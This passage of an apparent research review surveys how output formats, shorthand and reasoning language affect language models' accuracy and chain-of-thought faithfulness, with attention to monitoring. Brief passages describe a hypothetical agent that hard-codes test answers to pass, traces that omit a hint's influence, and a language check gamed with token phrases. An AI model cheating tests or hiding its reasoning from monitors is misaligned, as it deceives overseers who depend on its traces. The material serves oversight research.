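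Small models often did worse when the prompt asked for QuaSAR. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, fell from 79% to 73% on algebra. But small models trained on QuaSAR solutions written by GPT-4o usually outperformed those trained on ordinary chains of thought. So a notation that a model can't use well when prompted may become useful after the model is trained on it.

### Filling in a form

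Developers often want a model's output in a fixed format that other software can read. The most common is JSON, which labels each piece of content. For the television problem, a model might write `{"reasoning": "24% of 30% is 7.2%", "answer": 7.2}`. The reasoning is still in English, so one would expect the format to make little difference to accuracy.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that asking for JSON with specified fields greatly lowered some models' accuracy on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76% to 49%, Llama 3 8B from 75% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. When they asked for JSON without specifying the fields, only Llama's accuracy fell much. Fixed formats helped on some classification tasks, perhaps because they limited the answers the model could give.

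Two faults in the output explain part of the drop in scores. On a task about the last letters of names, GPT-3.5's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without a chain of thought and the text that followed could only justify the answer. Claude often produced malformed JSON. The parser failed to read about 60% of its JSON answers to the mathematics problems, so much of the drop in its score there may reflect formatting errors rather than worse reasoning.

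In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the JSON and prose prompts were not comparable. In one case, the JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming a tool. Kurt has an interest in the result because he works for .txt, a company that specialises in structured output, but this criticism is correct. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with structured output than without it on all three tasks that Kurt reran.

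In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced Kurt's result for Llama and then tested GPT-4o mini. JSON made almost no difference on two of the tasks. On the third, which involves tracking objects as people swap them, the effect depended heavily on the prompt. The model scored 93% in prose and 66% in strict JSON when the prompt included three worked examples, but 95% and 90% without them.

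A required format can lower a model's score in two ways. The prompt's request for the format gives the model more to do, and software may also enforce the format by blocking any token that would break its rules. Researchers disagree about which does more harm. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with four formats. In the six models with downloadable weights, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost almost nothing from the request alone. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite in three models. The request lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcement lowered one model's score by 1.2 points and another's by 25.3.

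Differences in the tasks may explain some of this conflict, because the second study used school mathematics, while Lee and colleagues used competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that JSON made no significant difference for any of four models on school mathematics, but a large difference for some of them on hard competition problems. Fan also tested a detailed prose condition, which asked for the same content as the JSON form (known values, approach, checked steps and so on) without any format.

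| Model | Chain of thought | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that reasoning and formatting compete for limited capacity, and that strong models have enough for both. GPT-4o mini fits this explanation well, since it lost 28 points even with four times the usual length limit. Haiku fits it less well, because it matched Sonnet without JSON and most of its loss came from reaching the length limit before finishing. Lee and colleagues also found that JSON didn't hurt Haiku 4.5's performance on competition mathematics.

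The length of the form probably matters more than JSON's brackets and quotation marks. GPT-4o mini scored 34% with Fan's long form but 51% when it only had to produce valid JSON. The most restrictive setting forced it to answer through a function call, a message addressed to other software. Its accuracy fell to 10%, and it wrote no reasoning before the call, so a monitor would have had almost nothing to read.

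### Reasoning before the form

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a very strict format limits a model. If the rules allow only "yes" or "no", the model can write only one token, so it gets only one forward pass. A model can't decide in one pass whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists think are different (TC⁰ and NL) are the same. A model that can write intermediate steps doesn't face this limit.

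The proof covers formats with a finite number of possible outputs. It doesn't apply to a JSON form with an open-ended reasoning field, where a model can write as many steps as it needs.

Their remedy is to change the rules from "an answer" to "some reasoning, then an answer". In the practical version, the model writes freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`. Software then enforces the format until the closing marker, after which the model can write freely again. *CRANE* reports results for school mathematics problems with letters in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for mathematics got these scores:

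| Method | Correct | Readable by software | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format enforced throughout | 29% | 99% | 27 |
| Free chain of thought | 29% | 82% | 155 |
| CRANE | 38% | 94% | 159 |

The enforced format produced well-formed formulas but left the model no room to work them out, while free chain of thought led to more formulas that software couldn't read. CRANE largely avoided both problems, though its advantage over free reasoning was smaller for most of the other eight models. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes a similar switch from free text to a fixed format.

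Fan tried a simpler version in which the model solved the problem in prose and then rewrote its solution as JSON. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Lee and colleagues found that separating the two steps helped their models too. Separating them also makes monitoring easier, because a monitor can read the prose and ignore the formatted version.

### Writing less

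Shorthand uses ordinary words and symbols, but far fewer of them. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step but use at most five words per step. One problem is to find how many lollipops Jason gave away if he started with 20 and has 12 left. The ordinary chain of thought takes six numbered steps, while the draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

| Task and model | CoT accuracy | CoT tokens | Draft accuracy | Draft tokens |
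|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-4o | 95.4% | 205 | 91.1% | 44 |
| School mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 190 | 91.4% | 40 |
| Dates, GPT-4o | 90.2% | 76 | 88.1% | 30 |
| Dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0% | 173 | 89.7% | 31 |
| Sports, GPT-4o | 95.9% | 29 | 98.3% | 15 |
| Sports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2% | 189 | 97.3% | 14 |

On school mathematics, the drafts used about 80% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by about four points. On the sports questions, which ask whether a sentence about sport is plausible, both models did slightly better with drafts. Much of the text in an ordinary chain of thought evidently contributes little to the answer on such easy questions.

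These prompts included handwritten examples of drafts. Without the examples, Claude's accuracy on school mathematics was 61.9% with no reasoning, 65.5% with drafts and 90.4% with a chain of thought. The drafts also averaged 74 tokens instead of 40. Even with the examples, four models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer scored between 8 and 27 points lower with drafts than with a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contains too few drafts of this kind, but did not test this. Their explanation would fit with the wider finding that accuracy tends to fall when models reason in encodings that are rare in their training text.

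The loss of accuracy also varies when questions include images. *SketchThinker-R1* (2026) compared draft prompts with full reasoning on four sets of such questions. Drafts used roughly half the tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4.2 points, with the largest loss on mathematics. Like *Chain of Draft*, *Sketch-of-Thought* (2025) is designed to save tokens while preserving accuracy, but it adapts the style of its sketches to the problem.

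Token counts and accuracy don't show whether a monitor can still detect problems in a shortened trace. In the lollipop problem, the draft contains everything a monitor needs to check the arithmetic, and is arguably easier to check than six numbered steps. The draft would be a worse record if something besides the arithmetic had influenced the answer. If the prompt mentioned that a professor thinks Jason gave away nine, a long trace would have room for "the professor's figure seems wrong, but I'll go with it", but a model limited to five words per step would probably use them for the numbers and leave out the professor.

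Existing evidence on length is hard to apply here. OpenAI's result favoured longer reasoning, while Chen and colleagues found that traces that hid hints were longer, but neither result came from asking a model for the same reasoning in fewer words. A hint test like the one suggested for code could compare full and drafted traces directly. Training might also teach a model to keep such clues when it shortens its reasoning.

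### Checking and understanding

A trace is checkable if some procedure can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it, and understandable if a reader can see what the argument is and why it works. Almost anyone can follow the voting argument in English, but someone has to translate it into first-order logic before a solver can check it, and only readers who know the notation can follow that version. A half-symbolic trace is more precise than prose, but a reader or another model still has to check it.

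Computer-checked mathematics shows that reasoning can be checked without being understood. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

If the software accepts the code, one can be confident that the theorem, as written in the code, is true. Someone still has to check that this is the theorem its author intended, which is the same problem as the reversed arrow in the voting example. A person can confirm both without learning why the theorem is true.

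A proof that nobody understands can still be very useful to mathematicians who want to know whether a theorem is true, but a valid argument is much less useful to an overseer who wants to know whether an agent is cheating. For example, the agent that stores the answers to three test inputs instead of repairing a function could reason that the tests check only those inputs, that a function with the stored answers returns the right result for each, and that such a function will therefore pass. Every step is valid, so a solver would accept the argument, but a person who read it in English would see at once that the agent was cheating.

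## Which human language a model reasons in: effects on accuracy and content

When a model switches from English to another human language, the main difference is how much training it has had in that language. A worse result in Swahili may therefore have little to do with Swahili as a language. A more basic problem for experimenters is getting the model to reason in Swahili at all.

### Setting the language

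The simplest way to set a model's reasoning language is an instruction, such as "Use Swahili to think and answer", but reasoning models often fail to follow it. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's traces. The model almost always reasoned in English when instructed to use French, and mostly in Chinese when instructed to use Japanese. The full R1 had the same problem with French.

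Prefilling works better: the experimenter writes the first sentence of the trace and lets the model continue. Qi and colleagues used translations of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language. A model given a Thai opening will usually continue in Thai.

Other methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains it further on example traces in the chosen language. A language-consistency reward adds to the score that a trace earns during reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on training the model, this reward is a simple fraction:

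language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the same fraction at half weight. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the target language is Ukrainian, a correct trace in English gets 1, a correct trace in Ukrainian gets 1.5, and a wrong trace in Ukrainian gets 0.5, so correctness still counts for more than language. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, instead describes a fixed bonus of 0.1, which a trace earns if a classifier finds that the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language.

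Software can also block every token from other languages as the model writes, much as it enforces JSON.

### What a prefilled sentence costs

Qi and colleagues tested six models on 370 questions in 11 languages. The questions came from AIME (a difficult American school mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MGSM (school mathematics). The table shows accuracy with an instruction alone and with both an instruction and a prefilled sentence.

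| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| Distilled R1, 14B | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

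For the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, prefilling raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language from 46% to 98%, and accuracy fell by about a third. On GPQA, the share rose from 42% to 97%. On MGSM, 94% of traces were already in the requested language before prefilling, so the slight rise in accuracy there is weak evidence that forcing a language is harmless.

Qi and colleagues write that the accuracy loss shrinks as models get larger, but their figures only partly support this. Among the R1 models, the largest lost the smallest fraction of its accuracy on the two harder tests, but it lost more percentage points than the smallest model, whose accuracy was already low. The larger Skywork model lost more than the smaller one on GPQA, both in percentage points and as a fraction of its accuracy.

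The 32-billion-parameter R1 model was consistently more accurate on AIME when it reasoned in English, even if the question was in another language. GPT-4o mini translated most of the questions, but translation errors can't explain the model's lower accuracy when reasoning in other languages, because the questions were the same with and without the prefilled sentence.

Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on 100 mathematics solutions translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. After training, nearly all its traces were in the intended language for Thai and Telugu, as were about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on all three tests. Training on 250 examples recovered very little of the loss.

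### Rewards for staying in one language

Reinforcement learning can unintentionally shift a model's reasoning out of the question's language. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the questions are in Ukrainian but the occasional English traces are right more often than the Ukrainian ones, later groups will contain more English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* calls this process cross-lingual collapse.

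In the main example, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, and Ukrainian almost vanished from its reasoning traces. The researchers then tried three ways to stop the model from switching languages.

| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
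| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Added bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Discarding traces that are mostly English | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

The loss of 7 to 9 points is relative to a model that reasons in English. Compared with the model before training, all three versions improved by 8 to 10 points while still reasoning mostly in Ukrainian.

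Four other training runs also kept the model reasoning in Ukrainian. Three made its sampling less random, and one mixed problems in four languages. Their accuracy was between 63.5% and 65.6%. In all, seven fairly different methods produced accuracies within four points of each other, which suggests that the loss comes from reasoning in Ukrainian rather than from a side effect of any one method.

Models don't always switch to English. The same Llama model gained 16 points in Thai while 84% of its words stayed Thai. But a small OLMo model, trained mostly on English, switched in all five languages tested. Harder problems also seem to make switching more likely. A small Qwen model kept reasoning in Korean when it trained on school mathematics, but used mostly English after the researchers added harder problems.

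DeepSeek introduced its language-consistency reward because R1-Zero, an earlier model trained only by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in ways that were hard to read. To measure the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without it. Language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores similar and slightly lowered coding scores. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these results only for the distilled model, which is much smaller than R1, though other researchers sometimes cite them as results about R1.

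Mistral had seen mixtures of English, Chinese and Russian in early training runs. It translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added the 0.1 bonus. *Magistral* reports that this kept the model in the user's language while maintaining performance, but gives no figures for the same model trained without the bonus. It does give AIME scores by language:

| English | Spanish | French | German | Italian | Russian | Chinese |
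|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.6% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 63.7% |

Mistral suggests that the gap may exist because it constrained the language the model reasons in. However, the model it started from had a similar gap, so the constraint may not have widened it.

Studies disagree about these rewards partly because they score models differently. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward raised a model's accuracy, but the model then responded to every question in English. *R3S* (2026) mainly scores responses by whether they are both correct and in the language of the question, so a correct answer reached in English to a non-English question counts as a failure.

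### Mixing two languages

Forcing a model to use one language also stops it from mixing in words from another. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that works well in both English and Chinese. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model switched languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese prompts, about seven times per problem, and in 0.6% of its answers to English prompts.

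About 4% of tokens were in a language other than Chinese. Many switches covered only a word or phrase, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. Li and colleagues point out that the two Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous, since one can also mean "meaningless" and the other "not yet defined", and that each takes two tokens instead of one. In other cases, the model got stuck in Chinese and continued entirely in English, often without solving the problem.

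Blocking English tokens lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. But on questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues think this is because such problems appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, while the model still tends to switch to English, which usually helps.

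The 5.6 points may overstate the value of mixing. If "undefined" is by far the most likely next word, blocking it forces the model into an unlikely sentence, and the model was not trained under this restriction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking itself may do some harm.

They also tried adding and removing individual switches between English and Chinese. A small classifier used the model's internal activity to predict whether a switch would help, and software then forced or blocked it. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, though the gains varied a lot between test splits. On the Gaokao questions, two thirds of the interventions favoured English, even though Chinese alone had done better than the model's own mixture. Some English apparently helped on these questions when it was used in different places from where the model had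 been using it.

### Why the costs differ

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure the cost against different alternatives.

| Study | Method | What the model wrote otherwise | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (32B R1 model) | Prefilled sentence | The wrong language in over half of AIME traces | 8.5 points lower on AIME |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Reward or filtering during training | English | 7 to 9 points lower |
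| Li and colleagues | Blocking English tokens | Chinese with a little English | 5.6 points lower on MATH500, higher on the Gaokao |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reward during training | A growing mixture | Similar mathematics, slightly worse coding |
| *Magistral* | Reward during training | A mixture | Reportedly none |

Accuracy tends to drop substantially when the model would otherwise have reasoned in a language it knows much better, as in the first two studies. Mistral's reward required less change, since nine tenths of the problems were in English and it mostly kept English reasoning in English.

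Li and colleagues' MATH500 result doesn't fit this pattern, because removing a small amount of English lowered accuracy substantially. Either those few words matter a great deal or the blocking itself harmed the model's reasoning. A reward during training gives a model thousands of attempts to learn to reason within the restriction, whereas blocked tokens and prefilled sentences impose it on a model that hasn't been trained to work under it.

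How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in its weaker language also depends on the difficulty of the problem. It can often solve a school mathematics problem in that language, so it loses little. AIME problems require a long chain of correct steps, and small weaknesses in each step can add up.

### Switches hidden by average scores

A model can also change language as problems get harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty and told them to think and answer in the language of the problem. The table compares the two easiest levels for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model.

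| Language | Traces in that language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

Accuracy rose on the harder problems, most likely because the model had stopped reasoning in the language of the problem. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two levels use different questions, but it fits with Qi and colleagues' results. Someone who saw only the score on the harder Swahili problems might conclude that the model reasons fairly well in Swahili, when it had barely used the language.

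The final answer doesn't always show that a model switched to English for its reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model never reasoned in Arabic at any level of difficulty, yet it nearly always answered in the requested language. But when Shafique and Marchisio let two models choose their own reasoning language, the final answers to the hardest problems were often in the wrong language for six or seven of the eight languages.

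### Training a model to reason in Greek

If lack of practice causes most of the loss, more training in the language should reduce it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned four models of 21 to 36 billion parameters on a large collection of Greek text, including about 59,000 examples of reasoning. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 traces were in Greek, even when the question was. Afterwards, about 98% of traces matched the language of the question.

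Accuracy hardly changed, with the best of 15 training variants scoring 76.5% on the Greek test, against 77.2% for the original model. Several differences may explain why this result is much better than the one Qi and colleagues got from fine-tuning. The Greek training set was hundreds of times larger. A model wrote most of its traces directly in Greek, rather than their being translated from English, and the researchers discarded the ones with wrong answers. The test was also easier than AIME.

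However, the test could have missed a real loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one variant three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some starting values, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Given this variation, they estimate that detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 training runs per variant.

This problem affects any study that compares models after separate training runs, including the comparisons of language rewards. The Ukrainian result is more convincing than most because seven methods gave similar scores. Prefilling and token blocking avoid the problem because the model stays the same.

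Training the models to reason in Greek also made them worse at following instructions about language. They obeyed a request to think in English less than half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not Greek, and 98% of the traces stayed in Greek. In the Ukrainian experiment, the same kind of reward had nearly eliminated Ukrainian. Perhaps the fine-tuned Greek model wrote so few English traces that training had almost none to reinforce.

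Languages also differ in how many tokens they need. On these models, Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so the same token limit allows less than half as much reasoning. Some apparent losses of accuracy could occur because traces reached the limit before they were finished. Shafique and Marchisio doubled the usual limit partly for this reason.

### Passing a language check

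All of these results depend on software that identifies the language of a trace, and a trace can pass such a check without much reasoning in that language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes a check that removes equations and then sorts the remaining words by script. A model could do most of its reasoning in equations and earn the reward by putting Ukrainian phrases between them. Russian words would probably count as Ukrainian too, because both languages use Cyrillic. The researchers required more than ten words so that a very short Ukrainian response couldn't earn the bonus.

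Averages over a whole trace can also miss a passage in another language, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos labelled each sentence in about 150 traces per condition. They also note that no Greek benchmark can distinguish a model that reasons in Greek from one that plans in English and translates at the end.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reviews studies reporting that models such as Llama 3.1 represent concepts in an English-centred way even when the prompt is in another language. A trace written entirely in Ukrainian could therefore still reflect processing that relies more on English.

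### Whether the language changes the conclusion

Linguistic relativity would predict that, besides losing accuracy, a model might notice different things or reach different conclusions because of how a language divides up the world. Li and colleagues motivate their study partly with Boroditsky's 2001 experiment on Mandarin and time, which later researchers could not reproduce.

*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) tests the idea more directly, using matched Chinese and English sentences about causes and effects. Chinese usually puts the cause first ("because it rained, the match stopped"), while English more freely allows either order. The study measured attention, or how strongly a model draws on each word as it processes the others. Models attended more to the cause and to connecting words at the start of the sentence in Chinese, and spread their attention more evenly in English. The models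 also did worse when a sentence used the less typical order, especially in Chinese.

The frequency of each word order in the training data can explain the effect of word order within Chinese. Cause-first sentences are common in written Chinese, so models see fewer examples of the reverse order in training. The amount of Chinese data can't easily explain the effect, because both versions of the sentence are in Chinese. The effect is some evidence that models pick up habits from the structure of a language, but it concerns how they read a sentence, not how they reason through a problem. When the models answered correctly, their internal representations of the Chinese and English sentences became more similar, so reading the sentences differently need not lead to different conclusions.

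*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity* (2026) varies only the language in which models reason and keeps the final output in English. Outputs varied more across repeated attempts when models reasoned in a language other than English. The gain was larger for languages more distant from English in the model's internal representations, and combining several languages increased it further. The outputs also covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

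The final output was always in English, so this is good evidence that the reasoning language affects content, but much weaker evidence that grammar or vocabulary is the cause. Languages represented far from English inside a model may also be ones it was trained on less, and its outputs could be more varied simply because it is less reliable in them. The cultural differences are even easier to explain without grammar, since Japanese text is more often about Japan and reasoning in Japanese could therefore bring up Japanese examples. The foreign-language effect in people is similarly ambiguous.

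On mathematics, the evidence points fairly clearly to unequal training as the reason accuracy differs between languages. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gave a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model the same problems in English and Chinese. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 46% of them in both languages, 36% only in English and 3% only in Chinese. If each language had its own strengths, we would expect the model to solve more problems only in Chinese. After training on Chinese problems, which led the model to reason in English for both versions, it solved 80% in both languages and 10% only in English. The Gaokao result is consistent with this, because models did better in Chinese on the kind of problem they have probably read mostly in Chinese.

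A proper test of linguistic relativity would require training two models from scratch on the same documents, one in English and one in a careful translation, and giving both the same questions. Researchers would have to use what they know about the two languages to predict a specific difference beforehand. For example, a model trained in Russian might describe two shades of blue as different more often than one trained in English. If the predicted difference appeared, neither the amount of text nor its subject matter could easily explain it.

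## Which human language a model reasons in: effects on faithfulness

A model can recall more facts in a language it has trained on heavily, and it doesn't need its chain of thought when it can recall the answer. Models might therefore depend on their chain of thought most in the languages they have trained on least.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested this with 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English and in professional translation. Four of the eight subjects mostly require knowledge (two medical subjects, world religions and general facts), and the other four mostly require reasoning (formal logic and three kinds of mathematics). Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers roughly estimated how much text in each language the models were trained on by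 using a large collection of web text, which contains nearly 3 trillion tokens of English and only about 43,000 of Yoruba.

### How far an altered trace moves the answer

Resck and colleagues adapted four of Lanham and colleagues' tests. In the first three, they cut the reasoning trace after its first third, replaced every character with a dot, or had another model replace one word with its opposite. In the fourth, that other model paraphrased the first three quarters of the trace and the original model finished it. A paraphrase should keep the meaning, but the paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes, so the researchers treat paraphrasing as another way of corrupting the trace.

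They then measured how much less likely the original answer had become:

drop = ln(probability before) − ln(probability after)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3, or about 1.1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 gives the same figure, because both are falls to a third of the starting value. Subtracting the raw probabilities would make the second fall look smaller. This would bias the comparison, because models tend to start out less sure of their answers in languages with little training text. The researchers call the logarithmic drop faithfulness, but it measures only reliance.

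The table shows how much the average drop changed with each tenfold increase in the amount of text in a language. A negative number means models relied on their traces more in languages with less text.

| Change to the trace | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced with its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Every character replaced with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| First three quarters paraphrased | −0.22 | −0.03 |
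| Last two thirds removed | −0.08 | 0.24 |

On knowledge questions, reliance on the trace was greater in languages with less text in all four tests, though the truncation result could be chance. For one-word mistakes, the average drop was about 1.2 larger in Yoruba than in English. On reasoning questions, reliance didn't rise as text became scarcer. The truncation pattern reversed, and the end of a trace mattered more in languages with more text. Differences in trace length don't explain this reversal.

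Eight languages are a very small sample for a statistical test, even with many answers in each. The researchers therefore reassigned the text counts to the languages in all 40,320 possible orders and checked how often a pattern as strong as the real one appeared. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was unlikely to be due to chance in three of the four tests.

On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake made 4% of answers less likely in English and 35% in Yoruba, counting only drops of more than about a hundredth of the answer's original probability (for example, from 90% to 89%). Most of these answers stayed the same. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

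When a mistake affected an answer, the size of the drop didn't depend reliably on the language. The average drop grew because more answers depended on the trace. If every affected answer dropped by 4, the average drop would be 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 in English and 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 in Yoruba. The difference of 1.24 is close to the observed gap of 1.2.

The contrast also appears when the same model answers the same question in both languages. On knowledge questions, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

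### Why knowledge questions might differ

Resck and colleagues explain these results with the Reliance Hypothesis, that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't simply recall the answer. Suppose the question is which vitamin prevents scurvy, and an experimenter changes "prevents" to "causes" in the trace. A model working in English will probably recall vitamin C anyway. If its training data included almost nothing about scurvy in Yoruba, it has to rely mostly on the trace when working in that language. A model has to work out an algebra problem in any language, so a shortage of training text should have less effect on how much it relies on the trace.

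The researchers tested whether confidence explains why models rely more on their trace when training text is scarcer. If missing knowledge lowers a model's confidence, and low confidence makes it rely more on its trace, then adjusting for confidence should weaken the relationship between training text and reliance. For one-word mistakes in knowledge questions, adjusting for the probability of the final answer weakened the relationship by 87%, but three other measures of confidence in the same answer explained none of it. Confidence also fell at nearly the same rate on knowledge and reasoning questions as text became scarcer, so it can't explain why reliance rose on only one of them.

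The data also show a Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across groups disappears or reverses within each group. On knowledge questions, the correlation between average confidence and average reliance on the trace was −0.97 across languages, so models relied on their traces more in languages where they were less confident. Within a single language, the correlation averaged −0.01, so a model's confidence in a particular answer predicted almost nothing about how much it relied on its trace for that answer.

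Resck and colleagues argue that a shortage of knowledge across a whole language would produce this pattern. This argument is not quite convincing, because their hypothesis is about whether a model can recall a particular answer. Models know some facts better than others in every language, so reliance should also differ between questions.

The measure of confidence may have hidden such a difference. The researchers recorded it after the model had written its reasoning, when 93% of English answers had a probability above 99%. A model that couldn't recall an answer at first may give it a probability near 100% by the end of its trace. Asking the model to answer without reasoning would better test what it can recall.

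### How secure the result is

The models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. Aya, a model built to be multilingual, did so for 4% of the Yoruba questions, and Llama for 13%. The missing data are a serious problem because the remaining answers may not be typical of what these models do in Yoruba.

The size of the edits also differed by language. The editing model changed a single word, as instructed, in 67% of the English traces but only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones, and it sometimes rewrote or shortened the whole trace. A larger edit would be more likely to change the answer.

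Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis under stricter conditions. For one-word mistakes, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank from −0.17 to −0.08 when they kept only single-word edits, to −0.06 when they excluded Aya and Llama, and to −0.04 when they dropped combinations of model, subject and language with fewer than 30 usable answers. None of the three smaller differences is statistically significant. Reliance still rose for knowledge questions in all three checks. The difference between question types was most robust in the dots test, which needs no editing model.

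This is decent evidence that small models rely more on their traces for knowledge questions in languages with little training text, and weaker evidence that reasoning questions are different. Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the variation in the amount of training text, so peculiarities of those two languages could strongly affect the result. Larger models may also have learned enough in Yoruba for the effect to shrink.

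### Planted errors and swapped traces in mathematics

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran similar tests on reasoning models, using 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They set the reasoning language with a prefilled sentence. In one test, they changed a number in the last sentence of the trace and recorded how often the model's answer matched the altered number.

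| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 (Qwen), 7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Distilled R1 (Qwen), 14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 59% | 28% |
| Distilled R1 (Qwen), 32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% | 40% |
| Distilled R1 (Llama), 70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 20% |

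The 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 models copied the planted number least often in English. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the error removed 16% of its original accuracy in English and between 63% and 75% in nine of the other ten languages. The smallest R1 model copied the number about as often in English as in other languages, and the 70-billion-parameter model copied it least often in Chinese. Qwen3 rarely copied it in any language, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that its training data included the problems.

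They conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English, but their truncation results don't clearly support this. When they removed the last third of the trace, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model lost 27% of its accuracy in English. It lost more in German (35%) and Swahili (43%), but less in Chinese (16%) and Thai (25%).

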